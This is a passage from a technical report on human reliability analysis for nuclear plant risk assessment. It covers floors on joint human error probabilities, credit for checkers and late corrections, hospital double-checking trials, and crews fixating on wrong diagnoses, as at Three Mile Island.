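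A floor also limits the error from a bad dependence analysis. In the example, an analyst who wrongly treats the three actions as independent underestimates the joint HEP by a factor of 7,000. With a floor of 10⁻⁵, the mistake makes no difference, because the correct and incorrect calculations end at the same value. Presley and colleagues accept that bad dependence analysis is a valid concern, since its quality varies widely between plants. The floor can also keep a cut set above the truncation limit, so a reviewer at least sees it.

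### Where 10⁻⁵ came from

NUREG-1792, the NRC's 2005 guide to good practice, says that the combined probability of all the human failure events in a cut set "should not be less than a justified value". It suggests a minimum of about 0.00001 "unless otherwise justified", because analysts would find it hard to rule out other dependent failures that they do not usually model, "such as even a heart attack". It adds that some combinations may need a higher value. EPRI thinks the NRC may have meant the figure as a prompt to look for overlooked dependence, but reports that people have often treated it as an absolute limit.

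The floor matters more with the NRC's rules of thumb for dependence than with THERP's equations. According to the guide, low to moderate dependence should make a later HEP 3 to 10 times its independent value. For the three actions, these factors give a joint probability of 0.001 × 0.003 × 0.01, or 3 × 10⁻⁸, which the floor raises more than 300-fold.

Heart attacks alone would not justify a floor of 10⁻⁵. If each of five operators has a 0.5% chance of a heart attack in a year, the chance that any of them has one in a given hour is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the other four could often carry on. A floor this high would have to be justified by all the omitted causes together, and nobody has measured their combined probability. Presley and colleagues say that neither 10⁻⁵ nor 10⁻⁶ has a particular technical basis. Analysts have used both for years, and both coincide with common decision thresholds.

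Other authorities chose similar values, which He and colleagues collected:

| Source | Value for the joint HEP |
|---|---|
| NRC guide, 2005 | 10⁻⁵, unless the analyst justifies less |
| ENSI, the Swiss nuclear regulator | 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁶ if the emergency response team supports the actions |
| UK approach | 10⁻⁴ for one operator and 10⁻⁵ for a team; 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷ with justification, for example if more than 12 hours are available |
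| THERP | Reconsider the dependence level at 10⁻⁵ for two related tasks by one person, or at 10⁻⁶ if one person checks another |

THERP's values are only a signal to check the analysis. The Swiss and UK values allow for extra people or time, unlike the NRC's single figure.

US practice varied just as much when EPRI surveyed it in 2010. Of seven responses from six utilities, three reported no floor for joint HEPs, though one of those three respondents reviewed very low values and ran extra calculations for any below 10⁻⁸. The other four reported floors between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, usually with lower values for accidents that unfold over many hours. At one plant the floor was 10⁻⁵ for two errors and 10⁻⁶ for three or four, which gave some credit for having more actions available.

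The US standard for PRA has since made a floor compulsory. In the 2009 edition, as EPRI quotes it, requirement HR-G7 was to assess the degree of dependence and calculate a joint probability that reflects it. In the 2024 edition, according to Thornsbury and colleagues, analysts must also define a floor. The change probably dates from the 2022 edition, because the American Nuclear Society (ANS), which co-publishes the standard, describes that edition as a substantial revision and says that the 2024 edition expanded only two other requirements on human reliability.

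NRC reviewers have also made analysts justify low values. In a question about one plant's fire PRA, NRC staff cited the floor of 10⁻⁵ in NUREG-1921 and said that each joint HEP below it should have its own justification. The Clinton plant's *Response to Request for Additional Information* answers a similar question about every joint HEP below 10⁻⁶ in its internal events PRA, which covers upsets that start with faults in the plant's own systems. When a model has thousands of combinations, analysts may find it much easier to apply the floor than to justify each lower value.

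### What a floor does to the results

In an invented plant, four cut sets make up the whole risk of core damage. Each frequency is the rate at which the upset and the necessary equipment failures occur together, multiplied by the joint HEP:

| Cut set | Upset and equipment failures, per year | Calculated joint HEP | Core damage per year, no floor | Core damage per year, floor of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
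| Pumps fail, no human error | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | – | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two errors | 0.001 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Three errors | 0.01 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Five errors | 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The floor almost quadruples the total risk. The cut set with five errors, which contributed 0.3% of the risk, now contributes 71%, and the pumps' share falls from 54% to 14%. Halving the pump failures would reduce the total by 27% without the floor, but by only 7% with it. A manager who relies on the ranking with the floor would spend less on the pumps and more on an accident that the crew already has five defences against.

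The new leading contributor also gives the manager little to act on. As EPRI notes, a floor stands for unknown causes, so it offers no basis for a better procedure or more training. EPRI contrasts it with another placeholder in PRAs, the rupture of the reactor vessel, which leads directly to core damage. Most plant changes do not affect the frequency of a rupture, so it cancels out when analysts compare the risk before and after. A floor does not cancel, because it is multiplied by the other terms in its cut set. If a change doubles the rate of the upset, for example, it also doubles the floor's contribution.

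### The dispute over a single value

Presley and colleagues object that a uniform floor applies equally to accidents with two or three chances of recovery and those with four or five. Once a combination of errors has reached the floor, adding another safeguard that depends on the crew does not lower the calculated risk and can even raise it slightly. Suppose three errors sit at a floor of 10⁻⁵, and the plant adds a backup pump that the crew must start and that breaks down 5% of the time. Core damage now requires either four errors, again with a joint HEP of 10⁻⁵, or the original three errors and a broken pump, with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The sum is 1.05 × 10⁻⁵, which is higher than before, although an extra pump that does no harm cannot make the plant less safe.

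A floor can also count the same cause more than once. Presley and colleagues consider two combinations of three errors that follow the same upset and have two errors in common. With a floor of 10⁻⁵ on each combination, the software adds them to get 2 × 10⁻⁵. But if the floor represents a single cause, such as a crew member's heart attack, that cause produces both combinations at once, and the total should still be 10⁻⁵. Larger models have more such combinations, and with a hundred of them the software would count a cause with a probability of 10⁻⁵ as 0.001.

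These effects have influenced regulatory decisions. The NRC grades problems at plants by their effect on risk, and EPRI reports that a floor of 10⁻⁵ has moved some problems from very low risk to "white", the next grade up. This has happened especially with events during shutdown, when safety depends heavily on operators. In such an assessment the upset has often already happened, so its low frequency no longer reduces the calculated risk. EPRI also expects floors to be among the largest contributors to calculated risk at plants with many redundant systems, such as European plants with a separate set of safety equipment in a bunker.

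The critics' case for leaving organisational failings out of the calculation is weaker. Presley and colleagues reason that poor safety culture affects every scenario, that PRAs also leave it out of equipment failure rates, and that regulators address it through inspections and other safeguards. These are good reasons not to let it change the ranking of accidents. But when a plant compares its total risk with a fixed limit, leaving poor safety culture out of both the human and equipment calculations makes the total too low.

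### When EPRI allows a lower value

In 2010 EPRI proposed floors that vary with the circumstances. It allows 10⁻⁶ for a group of actions with "very low" dependence, a grade that THERP does not have. For alternative ways to perform the same safety function, the group must meet four conditions:

- Enough time passes between the actions for the plant's behaviour to make clear that the earlier one has not worked.
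- The procedures require continuous monitoring and clearly tell the crew to try the alternative.
- An independent member of the crew watches for the need to act.
- An alarm signals that need.

Without the alarm, dependence is low and the floor is 10⁻⁵. The conditions for actions with different functions are similar, except that the crew must also have no overriding strategy of trying to restore the first function. EPRI sets no floor for moderate or high dependence and expects analysts to use the calculated values. It is therefore unclear whether the 10⁻⁵ floor applies to the example of three actions, which has one low and one moderate link and a joint HEP just below 10⁻⁵.

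EPRI also applies no floor to independent actions. To count as independent, actions must serve different safety functions at different times and have a success between them. This exemption has the same weakness as the HRA Calculator's rule about an intervening success, because some causes that a floor is supposed to cover, such as a staff shortage, can persist after the success.

EPRI moved the floor out of the main calculation in a longer 2016 report (3002003150). According to Presley and colleagues, analysts first calculate the risk with their best estimates and no floor. They then repeat the calculation with a floor on every combination, including those that truncation had removed. They can use 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ for ordinary upsets, though strong earthquakes may need a higher value. For very long accidents during shutdown they use 10⁻⁶, because anything lower is hard to justify from experience.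 If the plant still meets the limit for the decision, the analysis ends. Otherwise, the analysts identify the accidents responsible and describe in writing how the crew would respond and what would stop one error from leading to another. They then either accept the uncertainty or propose an extra precaution.

Suppose the limit for the invented plant is 10⁻⁶ per year. The plant passes with a floor of 10⁻⁶ and fails with a floor of 10⁻⁵. The result changes at a floor of about 6 × 10⁻⁶, so the decision depends on whether the probability that a crew fails all five actions could plausibly be higher than that. In 2010, EPRI suggested looking for such critical values. The method directs the discussion to one accident and keeps an arbitrary number out of the everyday ranking, but it does not supply the missing data.

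### One event for unanalysed dependence

EPRI's 2025 method, CDFM, puts the floor back into the main model as a single event for unanalysed dependence. Thornsbury and colleagues add this event to the fault tree and connect it to almost all the actions that follow an upset. If that event occurs, all the connected actions fail, just as a group's shared event makes every action in that group fail. EPRI had already suggested in 2010 that analysts use one event with the same name throughout a safety function to avoid double-counting.

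If this event has probability *u* and the modelled causes give a joint HEP of *J*, the total joint HEP is approximately *J* + *u*. An ordinary floor would instead replace *J* with *u* whenever *J* is smaller. With *u* = 10⁻⁵, the joint HEP for the three dependent actions is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁵ under the floor. Two combinations that follow the same upset share the same event, so the software counts it only once. An additional safeguard can no longer raise the calculated risk, because the event defeats the original actions whether or not the backup pump works. Gunter and colleagues list as a benefit of CDFM that removing a system no longer lowers the calculated risk. They also expect the single event to remove "noise" that can hide other contributors.

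The event lets an analyst see how much of the risk comes from unanalysed dependence and test that share by changing one number, but it does not reduce the share. With *u* = 10⁻⁵, the invented plant has a total risk of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and unanalysed dependence accounts for three quarters of it. Thornsbury and colleagues do not give a value for the event in their paper. A single event also applies the same value to a ten-minute emergency and to an accident that lasts all day, although the Swiss and UK rules and EPRI's own 2010 guide would allow a lower floor when there is more help or more time.

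## How much credit does a second check or a late correction earn?

Extra people and extra time also lower the estimated risk in the main part of a PRA, because an analyst can give credit for the added chance that someone catches an error. The analyst splits the error's branch of the event tree in two, according to whether somebody corrects the error in time. The probability of an unrecovered error is the HEP times the non-recovery probability.

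If there are several chances to catch the error, the analyst adds a branch for each. Every non-recovery probability is conditional on the earlier chances having failed. If two checks each miss one error in ten, together they miss one in a hundred only when the second checker catches the errors the first one missed as easily as any others.

The analyst also has to know whether the HEP already includes the correction. Parry, Forester and colleagues (2011), in *Towards an Improved HRA Quantification Model*, note that a crew constantly exchanges information with the plant and often has time for a "mid-course correction". In their model, an HFE occurs only if the crew's failure lasts long enough to change the plant irreversibly, so the HEP includes the chance that the crew does not correct itself. Multiplying that HEP by 0.1 for the same correction would count the correction twice.

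### Checkers, alarms and inspections in THERP

THERP gives credit for people who check the work, alarms, later steps in the procedure and routine inspections. For checkers, the 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann has a table of the probability that one person misses another's error during normal operation. Its main values are:

| Type of check | Probability of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with written materials | 0.1 |
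| Routine check without written materials | 0.2 |
| Special one-off check, with something to alert the checker | 0.05 |
| Check that needs active participation, such as a measurement | 0.01 |
| Check by the other member of a two-person team, or by a second checker | 0.5 |
| Check of equipment on which the checker's own safety depends | 0.001 |

A second checker catches only half of what the first one missed, and any further checkers earn no credit. An error with an HEP of 0.01 falls to 0.001 with one routine checker and 0.0005 with two or more. If the second checker were independent and as good as the first, the result would be 0.0001.

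The values are rough. The handbook's range for the routine check is 0.02 to 0.5, and Bell and Swain say such ranges are based on judgment and are not statistical confidence limits. The ordering of the values is easier to defend, because a checker can look over a colleague's shoulder and agree without looking properly, but has to produce a result when taking a measurement.

An alarm is a stronger safeguard as long as no others sound with it. The handbook puts the chance of failing to respond to a single alarm at 0.0001, but when ten sound together, the average chance of missing each one rises to 0.05. An analyst who takes credit for an alarm in a serious accident therefore needs to know how many others will sound at the same time.

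A later step in the procedure helps only if it reveals the error. If the operator has left a pump's outlet valve shut, a step to confirm flow will reveal it, but a step to confirm that the pump is running won't. Parry and colleagues also want the analyst to find out whether the crew routinely looks for confirming data and how easily it can get them.

Routine inspections offer many chances to catch an error, but those chances are seldom independent. If an inspector had an independent 20% chance each day of noticing a misplaced valve, the error would go unnoticed through 30 daily rounds about once in 800 cases. Swain and Guttmann let the same person's chance of noticing fall from one day to the next, which makes sense because someone who has walked past a fault for a week has come to regard it as normal. In an extreme case, staff at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio systematically overlooked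 continuing signs of acid corrosion and put off maintenance, as Boring and Gertman (2016) recount in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*. By the time an inspection in 2002 revealed the damage, only three eighths of an inch of steel lining remained in part of the reactor vessel's head.

### One error and one checker

Suppose an operator makes an error with a probability of 0.01, and a checker would miss it with a probability of 0.1 if the two were independent. THERP's dependence equations treat the checker's miss as the second failure:

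| Dependence between operator and checker | Checker misses the error | Unrecovered error | Factor by which the check reduces risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Low | 0.145 | 0.00145 | 6.9 |
| Moderate | 0.23 | 0.0023 | 4.4 |
| High | 0.55 | 0.0055 | 1.8 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Going from zero to low dependence matters much less here than it did for two reliable actions, where it raised the joint HEP almost 18-fold. The checker's basic miss rate is already high, so low dependence raises it by a much smaller factor. High dependence, however, removes most of the check's benefit, and a better checker can't restore it. Lowering the basic miss rate from 0.1 to 0.01 would cut the probability of an unrecovered error tenfold under independence, but only from 0.0055 to 0.00505 under high dependence.

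The 0.1 is a basic human error probability in THERP, so it must describe how often a checker working without the operator's influence would miss an error, not how often checkers miss their colleagues' errors in real work.

### Credit in later methods

The Accident Sequence Evaluation Program (ASEP) procedure, which Swain wrote in 1987 and Kelly and Boring label "simplified THERP", reduces recovery to a few rules. For errors before an upset, such as leaving a valve shut after maintenance, it starts from a human error probability (HEP) of 0.03. If a second person verifies the work with a written list, the HEP is multiplied by 0.1. A written check every shift or every day also multiplies it by 0.1, and a test that would expose the error multiplies it by 0.01. The two written checks together reduce the HEP to 0.0003. This calculation treats the checks as independent, which is reasonable if a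 different person makes the daily check and looks at the valve itself, but much less so if that person looks at the paperwork from the first check.

EPRI's cause-based decision trees, used in the HRA Calculator, tie the credit for recovery to the cause of the error. The analyst estimates a probability for each cause and then considers who might correct the error: the operator through self-review, extra crew in the control room, the shift technical adviser, the emergency team or the next shift. Dawson (2007), in *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events*, lists which recovery factors are available for different recovery times. Under the usual guidance, the analyst can credit the adviser from about 15 minutes after the reactor shuts down, the emergency team from about an hour, and a new shift from about six hours if shifts last eight hours.

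Suppose that an operator skips a step with a probability of 0.003 and that a misleading instrument causes the same failure with a probability of 0.003. Self-review might catch nine skipped steps in ten but would not catch failures caused by the instrument. The remaining failure probability would be 0.0003 + 0.003, or 0.0033. Applying a single factor of 0.1 to the whole human error probability of 0.006 would give 0.0006, less than a fifth of that.

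Analysts, including Thornsbury and colleagues, commonly multiply the HEP by 0.1 to credit the arrival of the emergency team. This assumes that the team acts as an independent checker who misses one error in ten. The factor is generous if the team gets its account of the plant from the crew that made the error, because at high dependence it would be 0.55. The assumption of independence matters more when an analysis combines several credits. An adviser, an emergency team and a new shift, each with a factor of 0.1, reduce the HEP a thousandfold. If the team and the new shift each have moderate dependence on the check before them, the reduction is about 190-fold.

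ATHEANA, an NRC method that relies on expert judgment, has no standard factors. Dawson describes how the analysts define the possible corrections, work out the time for diagnosis and action, identify the cues and when they appear, and list the extra people who could help. They then judge whether the cues are strong enough to overcome the reasons for the original error, such as an initial diagnosis that is hard to give up or other work that distracts the crew from new cues. The result is less repeatable than a table, but the analysts have to explain why the person who was wrong would notice the error.

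### Correcting an error and repairing equipment

PRA analysts also use "recovery" to describe a crew repairing a pump or the grid operator restoring off-site power. The formula is similar, with analysts multiplying the frequency of the failure by the probability that nobody fixes it in time. But this probability depends on time in a different way from the probability that an operator's error goes uncorrected.

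For off-site power, the analyst can use records of past outages, because the crew's state of mind has little effect on how soon a storm-damaged line is restored. The non-recovery probability is the share of outages that last longer than the plant can cope without power, for example longer than its batteries last.

For a human response, the analyst first subtracts the delay before the cue appears and the time to carry out the action. If damage would occur after 60 minutes, the alarm sounds after 15 and opening the valves takes 10, the crew has 35 minutes to decide. EPRI's time-based method, which Dawson also reviews, then uses a lognormal distribution of response times. If *m* is the median response time, *T* the time to decide, *σ* the spread and Φ the standard normal distribution function, the probability of no response is:

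1 − Φ[ln(*T*/*m*)/*σ*]

The table below compares the two kinds of recovery, using invented inputs. Half of the power outages end in the first hour, and half of the rest end in each hour after that. Crews take a median of 10 minutes to decide, with *σ* = 0.5. The last column assumes that 2% of crews have misunderstood the situation and do not correct themselves.

| Time available | Power still off | No response, time curve alone | No response, with 2% of crews mistaken |
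|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.79 | 0.083 | 0.10 |
| 40 minutes | 0.63 | 0.0028 | 0.023 |
| 1 hour | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.020 |
| 4 hours | 0.06 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.020 |

The time curve describes slow crews, and extending it to four hours makes the estimated chance of failure almost zero. But a mistaken crew may not be slow, and more time helps it only if something new arrives, such as an alarm or another person. An analyst who relies on the curve alone takes credit for a correction without saying who would make it.

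The two kinds of recovery can also interfere with each other. ATHEANA's guidance warns that operators may delay an action with bad side effects, especially when the repair of an alternative is "almost" finished. Parry and colleagues give the example of a crew that keeps trying to restore its main cooling system instead of using feed and bleed, which would protect the core but could be costly for the plant. The prospect of a repair thus raises the chance that operators act too late. Multiplying the probability of a failed repair by an independent HEP for the delayed action leaves out this effect.

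### What happens when a second nurse checks

Nuclear plants record few cases that show how often a checker misses an error. Hospitals are a better source of evidence because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it, but they had hardly tested the practice before 2010. Alsulami (2012) searched the literature up to October 2010 and found 16 articles on double-checking, of which only three were quantitative.

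*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks in a simulated case with planted errors. Two of the 22 single-check pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with seven of the 21 double-check pairs. The detection rate for a wrong vial was 54% with a single check and 100% with a double check, according to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*.

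These results are at least as good as independence would predict. If one nurse misses 91% of wrong doses, two nurses checking independently would both miss 83% and catch 17%, while the double-check group caught 33%. But the groups were small, and even if double-checking had no effect, a difference this large between the single-check and double-check groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time for the wrong dose. Four of the 22 single-check pairs also double-checked anyway, which probably made the two groups more alike. The effect of error type is clearer. Two thirds of the double-check pairs missed the wrong dose and none missed the wrong vial, so no single non-recovery probability would fit both.

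Nurses on a busy ward may check differently from nurses in a trial. In 2016, researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required two nurses to check 3,563 of these doses independently, without telling each other what to expect. Observers recorded how the nurses checked, and a reviewer who did not know how they had checked compared each dose with the patient's records.

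The nurses independently double-checked 36 of the 3,563 doses, or 1%. For 92.5% they made a "primed" check, in which one nurse gave the other information such as the name of the drug. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. These counts are high partly because they include departures from hospital policy and from the manufacturer's instructions. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double check as without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

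The rule took up about 133 nurse-hours a day and had no detectable safety benefit for the hospital. The interval doesn't rule out a reduction of about a third in the odds, because the comparison group had only 231 doses. The study also can't show whether independent checks work, since the nurses almost never made them. The 1% figure is more useful to a risk analyst, because the policy set out the independent procedure step by step with a flow chart, and an analyst who read it would have assumed the checks were independent.

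Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy left the choice to them. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the others. Less experienced nurses chose the check more often, which suggests that they asked for help when they were unsure. But the checks were not assigned at random, and nurses may also have skipped them when they were rushed.

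### A trial of truly independent checks

In March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* reported a randomised simulation trial that does test independence. It put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through 41 two-hour simulations, with two nurses in each. Every pair did both single and double checking, in random order. For double checking, each nurse had to check the drug, the dose and the other details separately. The simulations gave 640 chances to detect a planted error.

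The table gives the share of errors missed. The last column is the square of the single-check share, which is the share that two independent nurses of equal ability would both miss if all errors were equally hard to find.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Expected from two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.7% | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five or more years' experience | 36.8% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
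| Less than five years' experience | 27.0% | 33.0% | 7.3% |

Overall, if the first nurse worked as well in a pair as alone, the second nurse missed about two thirds of the errors that the first had missed (0.223/0.337, or 0.66). In THERP's formula, this corresponds to a degree of dependence of 0.49, almost exactly the high level. For experienced nurses, the degree of dependence was 0.17, close to the moderate level. The figures fit the handbook's scale surprisingly well, although the nurses were told to work separately. Some of the dependence probably arises because some errors are hard for both nurses to spot.

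Among the less experienced nurses, pairs missed more errors than single nurses did. This doesn't fit the scale, where the worst case is complete dependence and a second check adds nothing but does no harm. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the trial also found a likely reason for it in social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

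THERP's calculation leaves this out because it holds the first person's HEP constant when a checker is added. Suppose an operator with an HEP of 0.01 becomes less careful and errs twice as often because somebody will check the work. With high dependence, the checker has a 0.55 probability of missing the error, so the probability of an unrecovered error is 0.02 × 0.55 = 0.011, slightly more than the 0.01 without a checker.

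Other evidence also gives little support for mandatory checks. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm more than single checks do, and most of the comparative studies had not established whether the checks were independent. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes a hospital evaluation that removed mandatory double-checking for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 children. That is reassuring, but if the hospital relied on staff to report errors, removing second checkers may also have reduced the number of errors reported.

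ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, still recommends that hospitals use double checks selectively. Its evidence includes a study of anaesthesia errors in which a check by a second person was the most effective single measure. The results for experienced nurses in the 2026 trial support this position and are also evidence against applying one rule to every nurse and every drug.

### Why a told or trusting checker adds little

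A checker who is told the first answer tests only whether the action matches it. Suppose that a nurse calculates a child's dose as 5 ml instead of 0.5 ml, draws it up and asks a colleague to confirm 5 ml. The colleague compares the syringe with the number, and they match. This check can catch a slip in filling the syringe, but not the wrong calculation. Dependence is close to zero for filling errors and complete for calculation errors. To catch both, the colleague would have to work out the dose from the prescription and the child's weight before seeing the nurse's answer.

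Trust has a similar effect on a checker who has all the information. If the checker accepts half of the work without really looking and misses a tenth of the errors in the other half, the miss rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55, which is THERP's result for high dependence. The habit is understandable when a colleague's work is correct 99 times in 100. A signature on the form does not show whether the checker really looked. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* makes the same point about hospital records, where a check recorded as complete may have been anything from separate verification to a joint confirmation.

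Written aids help if they make the checker compare specific things. ECRI summarises a 2010 simulation in which nurses doing a second check looked for medicines prepared for the wrong patient. They detected 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that told them to verify the patient's identifiers. THERP's miss probability for a routine check with written materials is 0.1, which would apply to both conditions, but the observed miss rates were 0.85 and 0.2. Fosshage's *The Effect of Job Performance Aids on Quality Assurance*, from Sandia National Laboratories, reports that an aid had only a limited effect on how well observers did when they watched another person assemble a simple device.

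## Why do crews persist in a wrong diagnosis?

A checker who already knows the first answer tends to accept it, and a crew can likewise accept its own earlier diagnosis. Fixation means holding to a wrong diagnosis despite evidence against it. It is especially dangerous in an accident because the crew bases its next actions on the diagnosis, so every later action can be wrong even if the crew carries it out correctly. For example, a crew that wrongly believes the reactor has too much water will cut the flow, and may use the right valve to do it.

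A crew is fixated when it keeps a wrong diagnosis over time and passes up chances to revise it. A wrong first diagnosis is not enough, because readings early in an accident are incomplete and the diagnosis usually fits what the crew can see. Investigators can easily be unfair about what counts as a chance to revise, since they know the answer and can see at once which reading mattered.

De Keyser and Woods, who studied accidents and simulator exercises, described three forms of fixation in 1990. In "everything but that", people seem to consider many explanations but never the right one, and their behaviour looks incoherent because they jump from one action to another without success. In "this and nothing else", they repeat the same action or reread the same instruments, although nothing improves. In "everything is OK", they don't react to the change, and treat each warning as a false alarm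 or a minor fault.

Explaining warnings away is often correct, because control rooms produce many false alarms, but doing it repeatedly can cause trouble. Suppose a crew is 95% sure that the reactor isn't leaking, and then sees five separate signs that are each three times as likely with a leak as without one. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should fall to 7%. If the crew instead finds a harmless explanation for each sign, and so treats each as only 1.2 times as likely with a leak, it will still be 88% sure that there is no leak. Each explanation may be believable by itself, but a single leak would explain all five signs.

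### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

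After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and injected water. The operators watched the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. A high level there normally means the system is full. This time the leak was at the top of the pressuriser, and steam forming elsewhere pushed water up towards it, so the level rose while the system was losing water. The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because the pressure is then hard to control. Within five minutes of the first failure, they had shut off one injection pump and reduced the flow from the other.

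Later signs of the leak did not change their minds:

| Sign | How the crew understood it | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's indicator light went out | The valve had closed | The valve had lost the signal to stay open, but was stuck |
| High level in the pressuriser | Too much water | Steam was pushing the remaining water upwards |
| Hot pipe behind the relief valve | Heat from the brief opening, and a small leak known for weeks | Coolant was still flowing out |
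| Vibrating coolant pumps | The pumps were at risk of damage | The pumps were moving a mixture of steam and water |

The crew switched off two of the coolant pumps after 73 minutes and the other two after 100 minutes. This protected the pumps and ended the forced flow through the core. According to *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the wrong diagnosis lasted nearly 138 minutes. At that point Brian Mehler, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift, suspected the relief valve and had a second valve in the same line closed.

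His action stopped the leak, but the crew still did not understand the reactor's condition. The core was already partly uncovered, and the crew did not restore the full injection flow for almost another hour. About half of the core melted. Newcomers did not always correct the diagnosis. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, had arrived less than an hour into the accident and found the combination of high level and low pressure strange, but he did not identify the leak.

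Other operators had solved nearly the same problem without a newcomer. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a reactor from the same manufacturer. That crew also cut the injection flow when the pressuriser level rose, but it recognised the leak and closed the line after about 20 minutes. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. The misleading level therefore made the first error likely in both control rooms, but didn't determine how long the error would last.

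### The fire at H. B. Robinson

A crew can also neglect a danger without holding a false theory about it. On 28 March 2010, an electrical cable failed at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, a breaker did not open to isolate the fault, and a fire started. The reactor shut down, and the operators then had to deal with the fire, the loss of power supplies and a reactor that was cooling too quickly.

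Meanwhile, one way of cooling the reactor coolant pump seals had failed and the other was at risk. A valve had closed and stopped the cooling water to the thermal barrier. The charging pumps, which inject water through the seals, were drawing from a tank that was running low, and the automatic switch to another tank did not work. The crew was slow to notice either problem, though the seals stayed intact. About four hours after the first fire, operators reset an electrical relay before they had isolated the original fault, and this started a second fire.

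Under EPRI's method, this would be a case of wrong priorities, because the crew was focused on something else. Thornsbury and colleagues say that plant design and operating experience have made such failures less likely.

A wrong diagnosis does less harm when people can choose the right action without knowing the cause. During one heart operation, an infusion device kept delivering a drug that lowers blood pressure after the doctors had switched it off. They ruled the device out as a cause because they believed it was off, and nobody noticed it was still running until the fluid bag was nearly empty. But they gave the right drugs to raise the pressure, and the patient was unharmed. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants rewrote their emergency procedures on the same principle. Operators now follow steps that respond to symptoms such as falling pressure, so they can protect the core before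 they know what has failed. An analyst should therefore ask whether a misdiagnosis would make the crew abandon the procedure, or whether they would still take the right steps while puzzled about the cause.

### Which errors crews correct themselves

In a 1984 study, Woods analyzed 99 simulated nuclear plant emergencies to see how well crews correct their own errors. The runs covered eight kinds of event and 23 experienced crews. He separated errors in carrying out an intended action from errors in identifying the state of the plant. The crews detected about half of their execution errors but none of their misdiagnoses, which only someone from outside the crew caught.

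This is strong evidence against using one non-recovery probability for both slips and misdiagnoses. If the results applied directly to a PRA, the factor for self-correction would be about 0.5 for slips and 1 for misdiagnoses, so a general factor of 0.1 would be too low for both. But this doesn't mean that crews never correct a misdiagnosis. A count like this may miss a crew that misdiagnoses an event but changes its mind after ten seconds. The Davis-Besse crew corrected itself after 20 minutes, and the simulated crews that started feed and bleed late in the scenario from He and colleagues also corrected themselves.

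*Into the big muddy and out again* (Rudolph, 2003) examined how fixation develops among anaesthesia residents in simulated crises. Each of the 39 residents in the analysis took over the care of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed, played by a computer-controlled mannequin in a fully equipped operating room. The patient soon became hard to ventilate. Several diagnoses were plausible, but the evidence contradicted all of them except one, a plug of mucus that partly blocked the breathing tube. Some air still passed, but too little to keep her alive, and treating any other cause brought no lasting improvement.

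Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, describe the four ways in which the residents worked:

| Mode | Diagnoses | Tests and treatments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | Could not form one | Almost none, so no new evidence | Problem not solved |
| Fixated | Chose one quickly and kept returning to it | Repeated the same treatment | Problem not solved |
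| Vagabonding | Produced many | One or none for each diagnosis | Problem not solved |
| Adaptive | Formed one or more, and dropped those that failed | Worked through the steps for each | Ruled out wrong diagnoses and found the plug |

The fixated residents acted and looked at the results, but they interpreted them as support for the diagnosis they already had. Rudolph concludes that such failures come from limits in reflection and communication rather than weak technical knowledge.

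The vagabonding residents considered many diagnoses but tested none thoroughly, so telling people to consider more possibilities may not help. Morrison and colleagues turned the four modes into a computer model with three processes: acting, interpreting the results, and developing alternative diagnoses. In the model, each process can compensate for weakness in the others until a certain moment, after which the problem solver can no longer escape the wrong course. A later version of the work, *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (2009), concludes that some confirmation bias helps, which makes sense because a doctor has to keep a diagnosis long enough to test it. However, the researchers built the model from the same 39 residents and did not test its explanation of their behaviour on anyone new.

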